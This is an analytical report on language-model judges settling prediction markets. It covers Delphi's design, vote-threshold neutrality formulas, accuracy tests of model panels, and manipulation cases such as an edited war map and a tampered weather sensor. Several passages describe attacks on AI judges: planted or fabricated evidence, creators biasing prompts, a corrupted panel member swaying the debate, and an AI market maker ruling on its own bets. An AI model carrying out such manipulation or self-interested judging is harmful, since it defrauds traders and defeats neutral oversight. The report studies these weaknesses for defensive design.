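A person can trade through an agent by installing an add-on for a program such as Claude Code and giving it access to a crypto wallet, as Gensyn's *Get Started* explains. The person can then type an instruction like "buy 10 shares of outcome 0". The agent requests a price, sets the most it will pay and sends the order to the blockchain. Agents can also search for markets and trade without a person choosing each bet. Delphi's contracts treat all wallets alike, so the trading record doesn't show how much of the volume comes from agents.

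Delphi uses dynamic pari-mutuel pricing. In an ordinary pari-mutuel pool, as at a racetrack, all bets go into one pot and the winners divide it. If the pot holds $10,000 and there are 2,000 winning shares, each pays $5 before fees. Bettors don't know the odds until betting closes. The dynamic version quotes a price throughout, and an outcome's price rises as people buy more of it. Gensyn chose it for niche markets, where a trader may find nobody to take the other side of a bet. The usual alternative is an automated market maker, whose funder often loses money. In a pool, the creator can lose only part of the initial deposit.

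In the earlier examples a winning share always paid $1, but here the payment depends on how many winning shares there are. An attacker who buys many shares of a cheap outcome drives up the price and also splits the pot among more shares. The gain can't exceed the pot, which is probably small in a niche market. But if the attacker can predict or control the judge, even a small pot may be worth pursuing, particularly for a program that can check hundreds of markets at little cost.

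### What a second run can confirm

The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, even when the software is set to avoid randomness. Graphics processors split a calculation into many parts and may add up the results in a different order each time. The order affects rounding, and the small differences can build up until the model produces a different word. REE fixes the order and the rounding, so every supported machine gives an identical result.

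Each run produces a receipt that records the model version, prompt, settings and output. It also contains hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the recorded text. Another person can repeat the run and compare the results. However, a receipt from an older version of REE may fail on the current one, so the checker may need the original version. Because parts of REE are proprietary, an independent check still depends on Gensyn's software.

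A matching result proves only that the model gave this answer to this prompt, not that the data in the prompt was correct. Gensyn gives the example of a market on whether oil will exceed $120. The creator looks up the price, finds $107 and adds it to the prompt, and the model answers No. If the creator had entered $127 instead, the model would have answered Yes, and the receipt would have been just as valid. Traders could check the number against the named source themselves, but the receipt would not help them do so.

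A receipt also doesn't show how many other runs the creator discarded. The creator could word the same data in several ways and keep the version that produced the preferred answer. This was even easier with a cloud-hosted judge under the April instructions, because its answers can vary without any change to the prompt. If a judge answers a question wrongly in 5% of runs, a creator who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of getting at least one wrong answer to paste in. Automated settlement would prevent this if it allowed only one run.

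The two kinds of judge have nearly opposite weaknesses.

| | Cloud-hosted judge | Local judge in REE |
|---|---|---|
| Who collects the evidence | The model, by searching the web | The creator, under the April instructions |
| Can others repeat the run exactly? | No | Yes |
| Can the judge see the betting odds? | Yes, if a search turns them up | Only if someone adds them to the prompt |
| Models available | Leading commercial models | Open models, tested up to 72 billion parameters |

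### The argument for a neutral judge

Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* makes a mathematical case for letting a model give the first verdict. In the system it proposes, token holders can then overturn that verdict by vote. On Polymarket, the first answer comes from a person who can see the bets and may have placed some of them. Gensyn compares this person with a potato, which knows nothing about the weather but whose forecast nobody can influence by betting on rain.

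A good judge should be accurate and very hard to influence. Gensyn formally defines a judge as credibly neutral if, given the true answer and the state of the world, the probability of each verdict doesn't depend on the bets. A language model can come close to neutrality if the designer fixes its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its prompt before the market opens.

Let e be the chance that the first verdict is false, and a the share of votes needed to overturn it. An attacker controls some of the votes and wants a false result. All the other voters know the truth and vote for it. The attacker's task depends on the first verdict:

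1. With probability 1 − e, the verdict is true. The attacker has to overturn it, which takes a share a of the votes.
2. With probability e, the verdict is already false. The attacker only has to keep the honest voters from reaching a, which takes a share of about 1 − a.

Gensyn measures how easy an attack is by the share of votes that the attacker can do without. This is 1 − a in the first case and a in the second. Multiplying each by the probability of its case and taking the larger result gives the vulnerability:

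max{(1 − e)(1 − a), ea}.

Raising the threshold a makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The larger of the two is therefore as small as possible when they are equal:

(1 − e)(1 − a) = ea

1 − e − a + ea = ea

a = 1 − e.

Putting this value into either term gives a vulnerability of e(1 − e). If the judge is wrong 5% of the time, the best threshold is 95% and the vulnerability is 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75%.

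If bets can shift the first verdict, for example because traders can bribe whoever gives it, the designer can no longer treat e as fixed and has to allow for any value from 0 to 1. The first term is largest at e = 0, where it equals 1 − a, and the second is largest at e = 1, where it equals a. The worst case is the larger of 1 − a and a. Since these add up to 1, no threshold can bring the worst case below 1/2, and it equals 1/2 only when a = 1/2.

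Gensyn concludes that a simple majority, which it takes to be UMA's rule, is the best that such a system can do. (UMA's own rules require 65% of staked tokens.)

The table applies both results to several thresholds.

| Votes needed to overturn | Votes needed to protect a false verdict | Vulnerability with a neutral judge, e = 5% | Vulnerability if bets can shift the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 47.5% | 50% |
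| 65% | 35% | 33.25% | 65% |
| 80% | 20% | 19% | 80% |
| 95% | 5% | 4.75% | 95% |
| No vote can overturn | None | 5% | 100% |

A 95% threshold works best with a neutral judge but is close to the worst choice without one, because it makes it harder for token holders to overturn the first verdict, whether that verdict is true or bought.

### What the 4.75% leaves out

The vulnerability score differs from the chance of a false settlement. At a 95% threshold, anyone with slightly more than 5% of the votes can block the correction of a false verdict. If UMA's voters used this threshold, with perhaps 20 million tokens staked, blocking a correction would take little more than a million tokens, worth about $500,000 at the May 2026 price. BornTooLate.eth, the wallet at the centre of the Ukraine minerals dispute, had 1.3 million. When a holder of that size profits from one of the judge's mistakes,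 the mistake will probably stand. If the judge errs in 5% of a thousand markets, up to 50 could settle falsely.

Honest voters could cause the same problem by accident. The proof assumes that they all recognize the truth, but if just 6% of the votes go to the wrong side through carelessness or a misreading of the rules, a false verdict stands without any attacker.

The last row of the table suggests that the vote contributes little, since removing it raises the vulnerability only from 4.75% to 5%. By Gensyn's own measure, nearly all the protection comes from having an accurate judge that bets can't influence. The two-layer system is a proposal, and the April settlement instructions include no vote. Under those instructions, Delphi's safety would depend almost entirely on the judge and its evidence.

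The formula also covers partial influence, a case Gensyn doesn't work out. Suppose a judge is normally wrong 5% of the time, but traders can raise this to 20% in markets they target. With the threshold still at 95%, the vulnerability is 0.20 × 0.95 = 19%, four times the advertised figure. A designer who knew about the influence would lower the threshold to about 83%, but this would only reduce the vulnerability to 16.5%. The vulnerability is also 19% if nobody influences the judge but the designer assumes a 5% error rate when the true rate is 20%.

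### Predictable errors

The calculation so far treats every wrong answer as useful to the attacker. With more than two outcomes, an attacker may have bet on only one of them. Gensyn writes e* for the largest chance that the judge errs in a way that some attacker planned to profit from. The best threshold becomes

a = (1 − e)/(1 − e + e*),

and the vulnerability becomes e*(1 − e)/(1 − e + e*). Take a market with eleven outcomes and a judge that is wrong 5% of the time. If its errors fall evenly on the ten wrong answers, e* is 0.5% and the vulnerability is also about 0.5%. If they all fall on the same wrong answer, e* is 5% and the vulnerability goes back to 4.75%.

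Spreading the judge's errors evenly across the wrong answers helps only against a trader who must choose a target in advance. A trader who happens to hold shares in whichever wrong answer the judge gives can still defend it. A Yes/No question has only one wrong answer, so its errors can't be spread.

In its post, Gensyn concedes that language models' errors are rarely spread evenly. Models may favour whichever side sounds more confident, and they are more reliable in some subjects, languages and periods than in others. Gensyn says these "concentrated, learnable error patterns" make a judge easy to attack. It recommends testing each judge on questions with known answers, paying people who find biases, or opening a second market on the judge's decisions. Tests with known answers measure a judge's average accuracy on past questions, but an attacker will look for new questions on which the judge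 does worse.

Gensyn would also let the threshold vary with the judge's confidence. If the judge reports a 2% chance of being wrong, the threshold would be 98%, and if it reports 20%, the threshold would be 80%. This requires the reported chances to be right on average and independent of the bets. If they aren't, the method is most dangerous when the judge is confidently wrong, because the threshold is then too high for anyone to correct the error. A trader who plants convincing fake evidence might change the judge's answer and raise its confidence.

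### How bets could still influence the verdict

The weaknesses below are inferences from the published design and the definition of neutrality, not reports of attacks on Delphi.

Gensyn's definition of neutrality takes the state of the world, including the evidence, as given. Suppose a trader bets on rain and then gets a false reading onto the weather site that the judge uses. The judge reads the page correctly and answers Yes, so it is still neutral by this definition. But the bet has changed the verdict by giving the trader a reason to change the evidence. The error rate is no longer fixed, and the lower bound of 1/2 applies again if traders can alter the evidence at will.

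Gensyn recognizes this danger and lists robust data sources as a separate requirement, which it leaves to a later post. Its example is a Paris temperature market that settled on the reading of a single airport sensor. Every other source in the city disagreed, and one trader won more than $21,000. More sources would make such an attack harder but cost more to consult. Gensyn's chief executive, Ben Fielding, told Mavrou in *How the Creator Economy and AI Could Reshape Prediction Markets* that the judges don't predict anything and only have to reason about what the evidence shows. That makes their job easier, but it also lets anyone who controls the evidence largely determine the answer.

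The creator has the best opportunity to bias the judge. *Building Delphi* explains that creators keep a position in their own markets, and the April instructions tell them how to collect winnings from markets they have settled. Fixing the prompt before trading starts prevents the creator from adapting it to other people's bets, but not from writing it to favor a bet they already plan to make. For example, the creator could ask whether a company will "launch" a product this year, define a launch in the prompt so that a limited trial counts, and buy Yes from people who read only the question. Gensyn's templates guide creators to define terms and cover unusual cases, and careful traders can read the finished prompt, but the creator still chooses the definitions while holding a position in the market.

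Traders need to see the judge's model and prompt, but publishing them also lets traders ask a copy of the judge how it will rule, as mentioned earlier. With a local model in REE, a trader who knows what data the judge will receive can calculate the verdict exactly. Suppose weather sites write "T" for a trace of rain too small to measure, and the trader finds that the judge misreads "T" as zero. On a drizzly day, the trader can buy No from others who are selling it because they have seen the rain, without deceiving anyone or breaking any rule. In the earlier formula for an attacker's profit, p (the chance of a false verdict) would be close to 1 for this market, even if the judge is right 95% of the time overall, and c (the cost of influencing the verdict) would be little more than the cost of running the model.

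Some trading agents could do this without looking for errors. ETHGlobal's *Delphic Duel* describes a prototype from a programming competition in which two agents argue about a question and a third, running on Claude, judges the debate. If the third agent's confidence exceeds 65%, the program can automatically buy shares on Delphi. On a market that Claude also settles, such a program would tend to buy the answer that the market's judge favours, even when that answer is wrong. The price would then move toward the wrong answer before settlement, and people might take its agreement with the verdict as confirmation.

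As a remedy, Delphi could adapt Freeman and colleagues' suggestion of assigning judges only after trading closes, by publishing a list of ten models in advance and drawing one at random at settlement. The verdict would remain independent of the bets, and a trader would profit reliably only from mistakes that most of the ten models share. Traders would be somewhat less certain how borderline questions will settle.

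Finally, a cloud-hosted judge that searches for news about an election may find articles that quote the betting odds, or the market's own page. A judge that treats a price of 95 cents as evidence for Yes isn't neutral, since traders could sway it by pushing up the price. Swapping the betting positions, the test for neutrality given earlier, would reveal this bias only if the designer also reversed the odds in the search results. A local model avoids the problem, but someone has to choose what it reads.

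### Olas and other markets run by agents

Olas, a platform for autonomous AI agents, has run a similar system for longer. Its agents have traded since 2023 on Omen, a prediction market on the Gnosis blockchain. Olas describes four types of agent: those that create markets, those that trade, those that sell predictions to the traders, and Closers, which "finalize and determine market outcomes".

Market creators on Olas have different incentives from those on Delphi. According to *The Prediction Agent Economy*, Olas's creator agents had no real profit motive at the time of its publication and followed a fixed routine to produce markets from current events. They therefore had no financial reason to slant a question. Olas's traders pay research agents for a probability and a confidence score instead of analysing the news themselves.

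Olas' *Prediction Trader is Now Omenstrat* (2026) reports more than 13 million transactions across this system, 10 million of them between agents. These counts show heavy use over several years, but they don't measure how much money was at stake or how many verdicts were correct. Many of the transactions may be payments for predictions instead of bets.

Giving the jobs to separate agents removes a conflict of interest only if the agents have separate owners, since one person could run both a trader and a Closer. Even with different owners, the research agents and the Closers might use the same model and share its mistakes. A trader that bet on a shared mistake would win, and the bet would go on its record as an accurate forecast.

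Developers have built smaller versions at programming competitions. In ETHGlobal's *AgentMarket*, one agent writes questions, others bet, and a third group votes on the answers. Each vote comes with a fingerprint of the agent's research and a hardware-backed signature that identifies the model. These records show what the voting agent ran, but not whether its owner has also placed a bet.

In *Omen*, a project unrelated to the Gnosis market of the same name, an AI market maker built by perpetualEX proposes questions, bets on them against human traders and then decides who won. The AI knows its own position when it gives the verdict, so the design does nothing to ensure neutrality. If nobody can overturn its decisions, its vulnerability in Gensyn's worst case is 100%.

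## AI judges tested on settled market questions

Gensyn has published no error rate for Delphi's judges, but researchers can estimate how often such judges fail by comparing language models' answers to old market questions with the official results. In an early test, Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, GPT-4o answered 1,660 Polymarket questions that had each drawn more than $100,000 in trading. It got 89.3% right overall, 99.7% in sports and 84.3% in politics. Chainlink sells oracle services, and it didn't check whether GPT-4o's training data included some of the answers. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) gives a higher accuracy, 98.2%, for the answers that people propose to UMA, though on a different set of questions.

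A market that relies on one model also gives an attacker a single target. An obvious remedy is a panel of models that might catch one another's mistakes and outvote a corrupted member.

### Three models on 1,189 Kalshi questions

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested panels of AI judges on 1,189 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi. All the markets had closed in May 2025 or later, so the models were unlikely to have learned the results in training. For each question, a search engine collected up to ten sources, and GPT-5 nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B all read the same set. (Some of the tables label GPT-5 nano as GPT-4o.) Each model answered Yes or No and rated its confidence from 0 to 1.

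Kota combined the answers in three ways. One was a simple majority vote, and another weighted each vote by the model's confidence. In the third, a debate, each model read the other two models' reasoning and could change its answer before the vote.

| Judge | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B alone | 81.24% |
| GPT-5 nano alone | 82.34% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 82.42% |
| Majority vote | 82.93% |
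| Confidence-weighted vote | 83.43% |
| Debate, then majority vote | 76.11% |

A judge that always answered No would have scored 59%. The best panel beat the best single model by only 12 questions. Kota calls this gain significant but reports no significance test. The weighted panel's accuracy varied by subject, from about 93% in sports and finance to 66% in crypto and 58% for questions about companies. An attacker would choose markets in the subjects where the panel is least accurate.

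These were small or older models, and nobody seems to have published a newer panel test on market questions. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes, but a panel's advantage over its best member depends on the members making different mistakes, and newer models may make the same ones.

### Why three judges did little better than one

If three judges were each right 82% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right with probability 0.82³ = 55.1%, and exactly two would be right with probability 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 = 36.3%. The majority would therefore be right 91.4% of the time, far above the 83% that Kota measured.

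The difference comes from correlated errors. A correlation r of 0 means that one judge's mistakes tell you nothing about another's, and 1 means that both fail on exactly the same questions. Kota found correlations of 0.53, 0.58 and 0.69 for the three pairs. If two judges each err with probability e, the chance that both are wrong is

e² + r × e(1 − e).

For e = 18%, this is 3.2% with independent errors and about 12% with a correlation of 0.6.

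The majority is wrong when at least two judges are. To get that probability, add up the chances for the three pairs and subtract twice the chance that all three are wrong, since the sum counts that case three times. Kota's figures reproduce the panel's actual error rate:

| | Independent judges | Kota's panel |
|---|---|---|
| Two given judges both wrong (average) | 3.24% | 12.08% |
| All three wrong | 0.58% | 9.59% |
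| Majority wrong | 8.6% | 17.1% |

All three models were wrong together on 114 questions, and no method of counting their votes could have corrected those errors. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong together on about seven questions.

Kota describes four of these mistakes in detail. In one, the question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* that season. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned it, and all three models answered No. In another, the sources implied that a budget bill would cut Medicaid by more than $800 billion, but the models answered No because no source confirmed that the bill had become law. The true answer was Yes in all four cases. Four chosen examples don't establish a general bias, but if the panel tends to miss poorly reported events, that is the kind of predictable error Gensyn warned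 about.

### How many independent opinions a panel holds

A standard formula from survey statistics converts the correlation into an effective number of judges. If N judges have errors with the same variance s² and an average correlation r, the variance of their average error is s²(1 + (N − 1)r)/N. For M independent judges it would be s²/M. Setting the two equal gives

M = N/(1 + (N − 1)r).

Kota's three models had an average correlation of 0.60, so they were equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.60), or about 1.4, independent judges. Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.60, or about 1.7.

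Somewhat newer models show the same problem on a different task. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether one sentence follows from another. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same quality.

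Choosing models from different companies helped little. The most similar pair in Kohli's panel was Claude and Gemini, with a correlation of 0.60. Some of the test sentences were so ambiguous that the human readers disagreed about them too, so clearly worded market questions might produce less overlap. But on a second test, in which the models chose the better of two responses, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.0 independent judges, even though they were right much more often.

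### What went wrong in the debate

Kota attributes the debate's low score to "persuasive error propagation", in which a confidently wrong model talks a correct one out of its answer, but the counts don't support this as the main cause. Reading the other models' arguments led models to change 88 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. The net loss was two correct individual answers, while the debating panel got 81 fewer questions right than the simple majority vote.

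Most of the gap, 60 of the 81 lost questions, was already there before any model had read another's argument. In the debate run, the models' first answers were unanimous on 1,002 questions and right on 804 of them. In the independent run, they were unanimous on 978 and right on 864. The first round of the debate was meant to be identical to the independent run, but the debate used different prompts, which could explain the difference. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, measured such an effect in Llama-3.3-70B, one of the models Kota used. Debate instructions cut its accuracy on factual questions from 64% to 53% even when it worked alone.

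In one set of debates between small models in *SLMJury* (2026), wrong arguments persuaded the correct model in 35–40% of the cases where the models initially disagreed. Overall accuracy fell only from 87.8% to 87.0%, because models that agreed at the start never debated.

### A panel with one corrupted member

Kota tested only models that were trying to answer correctly. Suppose the owner of one model holds a position and makes that model vote for the false answer every time. If the models vote without talking, the false answer wins whenever at least one of the two honest models is wrong. Based on Kota's error rates, both honest models would be right on 75% to 77% of questions, depending on which model the attacker controls. The panel's accuracy would therefore fall from 83% to about 76%.

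Correlated errors help here because judges who tend to fail together disagree less often, which gives the corrupted member fewer chances to cast the deciding vote. If their errors were independent, two judges who are each right 82% of the time would both be right on only 67% of questions.

A debate gives the corrupted member a second way to win, because it can get a 2–1 majority by persuading just one honest model to abandon the right answer. If an honest model can persuade others of a wrong answer by mistake, a dishonest one can presumably do it on purpose. It might also invent evidence, although on a panel like Kota's the other models could check its claims against their own copies of the sources.

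Tests on general questions disagree about how large this danger is. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which one adversary among three debaters cut accuracy by 10 to nearly 40 percentage points. Its own test was more reassuring. Three of five agents colluded on a wrong answer, but they changed the verdict on only 28.3% of the questions that the panel otherwise got right, and 3.3% of the honest agents who began with the right answer gave it up. Three colluders would win every simple vote among five, but in this test another model read the final answers and wrote the verdict instead of counting votes. That protects against a corrupt majority, but it lets whoever controls the last model decide the outcome.

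A panel member can also be honest but misinformed. Becker and colleagues gave a false passage to one, two or all three members of a panel and compared debate with a majority vote by models that had read the same material. With one misinformed member, debate was never significantly better than voting, and it was 7 to 12 percentage points worse on moral questions. Debate helped only when at least two members had read the false passage, and then by up to 24 points. Market operators who expect at most one bad judge in three should probably keep the judges from talking to each other.

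### When to let the panel decide alone

Kota proposes settling questions automatically only if all three models agree and their average confidence is high, and sending the rest to people. The table divides the questions at the median confidence, 0.91.

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 97.87% correct (563 questions) | 75.42% correct (415) |
| Two against one | 56.52% correct (46) | 58.18% correct (165) |

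The top left cell covers 47% of the questions and contains only 12 false verdicts. Accuracy may be lower on new markets, because Kota set the dividing line using these same questions.

Under this rule, a single corrupted member can't produce a false verdict when both honest models are right. It can only disagree, which sends the question to human judges. That might suit an attacker who has more influence over the humans, such as one who holds many UMA tokens.

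The 12 false verdicts are harder to deal with because nothing marks them as wrong. They are 2.1% of the automatic settlements, so anyone who bought the apparently losing side of all 563 questions at two cents would roughly break even without influencing a judge. A trader who knew the true answers and ran the three models in advance could buy that side of only those 12 questions.

Letting judges decline to answer might remove some of these errors. Kota's models had to answer Yes or No even when the sources didn't contain the answer. *CruxBench* (2026), a forecasting benchmark that uses a language model to settle its questions, tells the model to mark a question as unresolvable if it is uncertain. This works only if the model detects that information is missing, and in the Glen Powell case the ten sources looked complete.

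### Ten traders worth 1.4

Traders can share mistakes just as judges can. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated markets in which ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, bet on questions about common misconceptions. Each agent started with $100, saw the current price, and bought an answer if its confidence was higher than the price.

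The agents' errors had a correlation of 0.70. By the same formula, the ten agents together had as much information as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4, independent forecasters. Adding more copies didn't improve accuracy. Markets with 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents were right between 66% and 70% of the time, while one agent working alone was right 70% of the time. Copies that answered separately, without a market, had an error correlation of 0.68, so seeing the same price didn't cause the correlation. Between models from different developers, the correlation was 0.40.

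Begin and colleagues trace much of the overlap to preference training, a late stage in which developers show a model pairs of answers and train it to favour the better one. They compared the same models before and after this stage.

| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
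| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained by a Princeton group | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The Princeton model shows the largest jump but is the weakest evidence, because before preference training it was barely better than a coin toss, and random guesses don't correlate. The Tulu results are more convincing because those models already knew many of the answers. Their accuracy also rose, so the comparison doesn't show that a market would be better off with less-trained models. Questions about popular misconceptions may exaggerate the overlap, since all the models learned from text that repeats those misconceptions.

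Giving the ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. Mixing two model families lowered it to about 0.40. Even then, ten agents were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent agents.

### If the judge runs on the traders' model

Now suppose that a copy of the traders' model also settles the market. If judge and trader each err with probability e, the chance that the trader is wrong when the judge is wrong follows from the earlier formula:

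e + r(1 − e).

When one AI judge gets a question wrong, the chance that a second judge also gets it wrong depends on how correlated their errors are. With an 18% error rate, that chance is 74% for two copies of the same model, based on the correlation of 0.68 that Begin and colleagues found. It is 51% for models from different developers, which have a correlation of 0.40, and would be 18% if the errors were independent.

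The judge's copies would therefore have bet on the wrong answer in most of the markets that the judge gets wrong. The price and the verdict could then agree and both be wrong without any communication, bribery or planning between the traders and the judge, as in the earlier example of a Claude-based trader on Delphi.

UMA's Truth Bot, as Kota describes it, uses a common safeguard by checking its answers against live Polymarket prices. A mismatch can reveal a mistake when the traders have independent information, but not if they run on the judge's model. The check also weakens credible neutrality because it lets bets influence which answers pass.

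Neither study measured collusion between traders and judges. Begin and colleagues scored their markets against an answer key instead of using an AI judge, and Kota tested judges without any traders. No published experiment seems to have combined the two. A researcher could run markets with one model as the trader and settle each question twice, once with a copy of that model and once with a different model. The researcher could then count how often the price and the verdict agree on a false answer under each judge.

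### Agreement with UMA is not accuracy

Disputed questions matter most for manipulation, and they are rare. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes against 159,447 proposed answers on Polymarket, or about 1%. A judge could do well on ordinary questions and still fail on disputed ones.

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested five models with web search on 259 questions that Polymarket users had disputed and UMA had since settled. They asked each model every question three times and counted its majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA's result on 232 questions (89.58%), Qwen Max on 89%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 88%, GPT-4o on 78%, and a version of GPT-4o built for search on 71%. The researchers told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision, but searches could still have returned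 later articles that reported the result.

Many of these questions may never have reached a vote. Wen and colleagues describe a typical history as a proposal, a dispute, a second proposal and a settlement. Under Polymarket's procedure, a question goes to the token holders only after a second dispute. In the typical history, then, the model agreed with a second proposal that nobody challenged, which was probably easier than predicting a contested vote.

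Wen and colleagues treat UMA's result as the correct answer, although UMA's voters may have bets on the question. A model that read the rules of the Ukraine minerals market and correctly answered No would be marked wrong. A final result isn't necessarily correct either. Nechepurenko calls an answer final once nobody can challenge it in the ordinary way, and adds that this is "not a claim about metaphysical truth".

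Even a few false results make the score hard to interpret. Suppose UMA was wrong on 13 of the 259 questions, or 5%. DeepSeek was right 94.6% of the time if all 13 are among the 27 questions on which it disagreed with UMA, but only 84.6% if they are all among the 232 on which it agreed.

Voters' errors can make a model's score too low or too high, depending on their cause. If voters chose a false answer because they had bet on it, a model with no bet would probably disagree, and its true accuracy would be higher than its score. If the voters and the model relied on the same misleading article, the model would be marked correct for a wrong answer. A model that searches the web may also agree with the voters because it found the betting odds or arguments written by people with money on the outcome.

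Repeating the question doesn't reveal such errors, because a model can repeat a mistake as reliably as a correct answer. Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times on 96% of the disputes.

In a better test, reviewers with no bets would decide the 27 disagreements and a sample of the agreements without seeing UMA's result. Researchers could then compare disputes where voters had bets with disputes where they had none. If models disagreed with UMA more often when voters had bets, and the reviewers sided with the models, that would be much stronger evidence for AI judges than a high rate of agreement with UMA.

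## Planted evidence, from a war map to fabricated news

In the mistakes that Kota describes, the judges read honest but incomplete sources. A trader can also mislead an honest judge by planting evidence, without bribes, votes or any contact with the judge. This section first describes incidents from 2025 and 2026, and nothing suggests that an AI agent took part in them. It then describes experiments that used language models.

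### An edited war map

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a research group in Washington, publishes an online map of the front lines in Ukraine. Polymarket used the map to settle a market on whether Russia would capture the town of Myrnohrad by November 15, 2025. Traders had put $1.3 million into the market, and few observers expected it to resolve Yes. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* mentions possible profits of up to 33,000%, which means some Yes shares cost about 0.3 cents.

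Someone then edited the map to show a Russian advance that had not happened. The market paid out on Yes, after which the advance disappeared from the map, according to 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*. ISW (2025) confirmed an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" and apologized.

The motive for the edit is uncertain. ISW's statement doesn't mention betting or name anyone. On November 18, ISW removed one researcher's name from its website. An unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that ISW had fired him, but ISW did not confirm this. Neither news report identifies a bet by the person who made the edit. The timing is also unclear. 404 Media reports that the false advance appeared on the map just before 10:48 UTC on November 15, early morning in Washington, while ISW dates the edit to the following night. The two accounts would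 agree if 404 Media's time were for November 16, but that is a guess.

Whoever settled the market read the map correctly, and a careful LLM judge with the same instructions would also have answered Yes. Some traders suspect this wasn't the only case. In late October, shortly before another market settled, ISW's map showed Russian forces holding a railway in Kupiansk, while two rival maps did not. That is weak evidence, because maps made in good faith often disagree about a moving front.

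### A heated sensor in Paris

Gensyn's example of a bad data source, the Paris temperature market, led to a police complaint. Polymarket settled its daily contracts on the highest temperature in Paris with one automatic sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport. On the evening of April 6, 2026, the sensor's reading suddenly jumped by 4°C. On the evening of April 15, the temperature had peaked at 18.8°C and was falling when the reading rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Bets on the two days totaled about $1.4 million, and each day's volume was more than double the usual.

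One trader bet $119 that 18°C would not be the day's high and made a profit of $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The shares therefore cost about half a cent each, so a bet at that price would break even if it won slightly more than once in 200 tries. The $119 stake was 20 times the trader's typical bet. The trader deleted the account after meteorologists ruled out a natural cause.

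France's weather service, Météo-France, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data system. By late April an investigation was under way, but nobody had confirmed the cause of the readings, according to Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*. Traders and weather enthusiasts speculated that someone had used a lighter or a battery-powered hair dryer on the sensor. The readings, bets and complaint are documented, but the link between the bettor and the sensor is still only suspected.

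Members of a French weather association flagged the first jump the same evening, but Polymarket kept using the sensor, and the second jump came nine days later. On April 19, Polymarket switched to a station at another Paris airport, Le Bourget, so it still relied on a single source. Any tampering could also have harmed people who had not bet, because pilots and air traffic controllers use the same readings for takeoffs and landings.

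Bettors may also pressure the people who report the evidence. Insurance Journal mentions an Israeli journalist who accused Polymarket users of pressing him to change a story about missile strikes.

### Real trades that moved the Bitcoin price

Dai and colleagues found late Bitcoin orders around Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract. Unlike in the map and sensor cases, the evidence was genuine. The study's main sample covers about 16,000 contracts, according to *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (Heid, 2026). Dai and colleagues ranked the contracts by how unusual the Bitcoin orders were in the last ten seconds, without using the bets or the results, and classed the top tenth as manipulated. In these contracts, 821 of about 243,000 accounts made a combined $8.2 million, while retail traders lost $7.6 million.

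The 821 accounts are only suspected of manipulation, because Dai and colleagues identified them by their profits. Their record on the other contracts, where they only broke even, is more telling.

The price gives better evidence. When a contract was near even just before the close, about a quarter of the last-second price movement reversed within ten seconds. A movement caused by news would have lasted. Dai and colleagues reject the innocent explanation that traders were hedging, or buying and selling Bitcoin to offset the risk of their bets, because large orders also arrived when one side was almost certain to win and traders had almost no risk left to offset.

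A longer contract removed most of the effect. Orders in the last ten seconds rose by about 50% for the five-minute contract but only 7% for the fifteen-minute one, and the price did not reverse afterwards. In fifteen minutes, ordinary trading usually moves Bitcoin's price far enough that a small push at the end cannot change the result.

### One false article among real news

A language model that searches the web depends on sources it can't inspect. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested how a single false news article changes such models' forecasts. Their attacker knows only the question and can only publish. The test used 183 questions about stocks and 308 settled questions about sports, politics and economic data from Polymarket, Kalshi and a forecasting benchmark. For each period, Zhang and Stadie built an archive of genuine news from the two weeks before the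 forecast date and removed passages that revealed later outcomes.

The researchers first gave the false article directly to models from five companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. Of the forecasts that had pointed the other way, 82% on stocks and 74% on market questions switched to the article's side. On a second run without the article, 17% of opposing stock forecasts and about 5% of those on market questions switched anyway.

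A genuine article in the same position changed 22% of stock decisions and 17% of market decisions, compared with 64% and 52% for the false one. The models were therefore reacting mainly to the false claim, not just to a new document.

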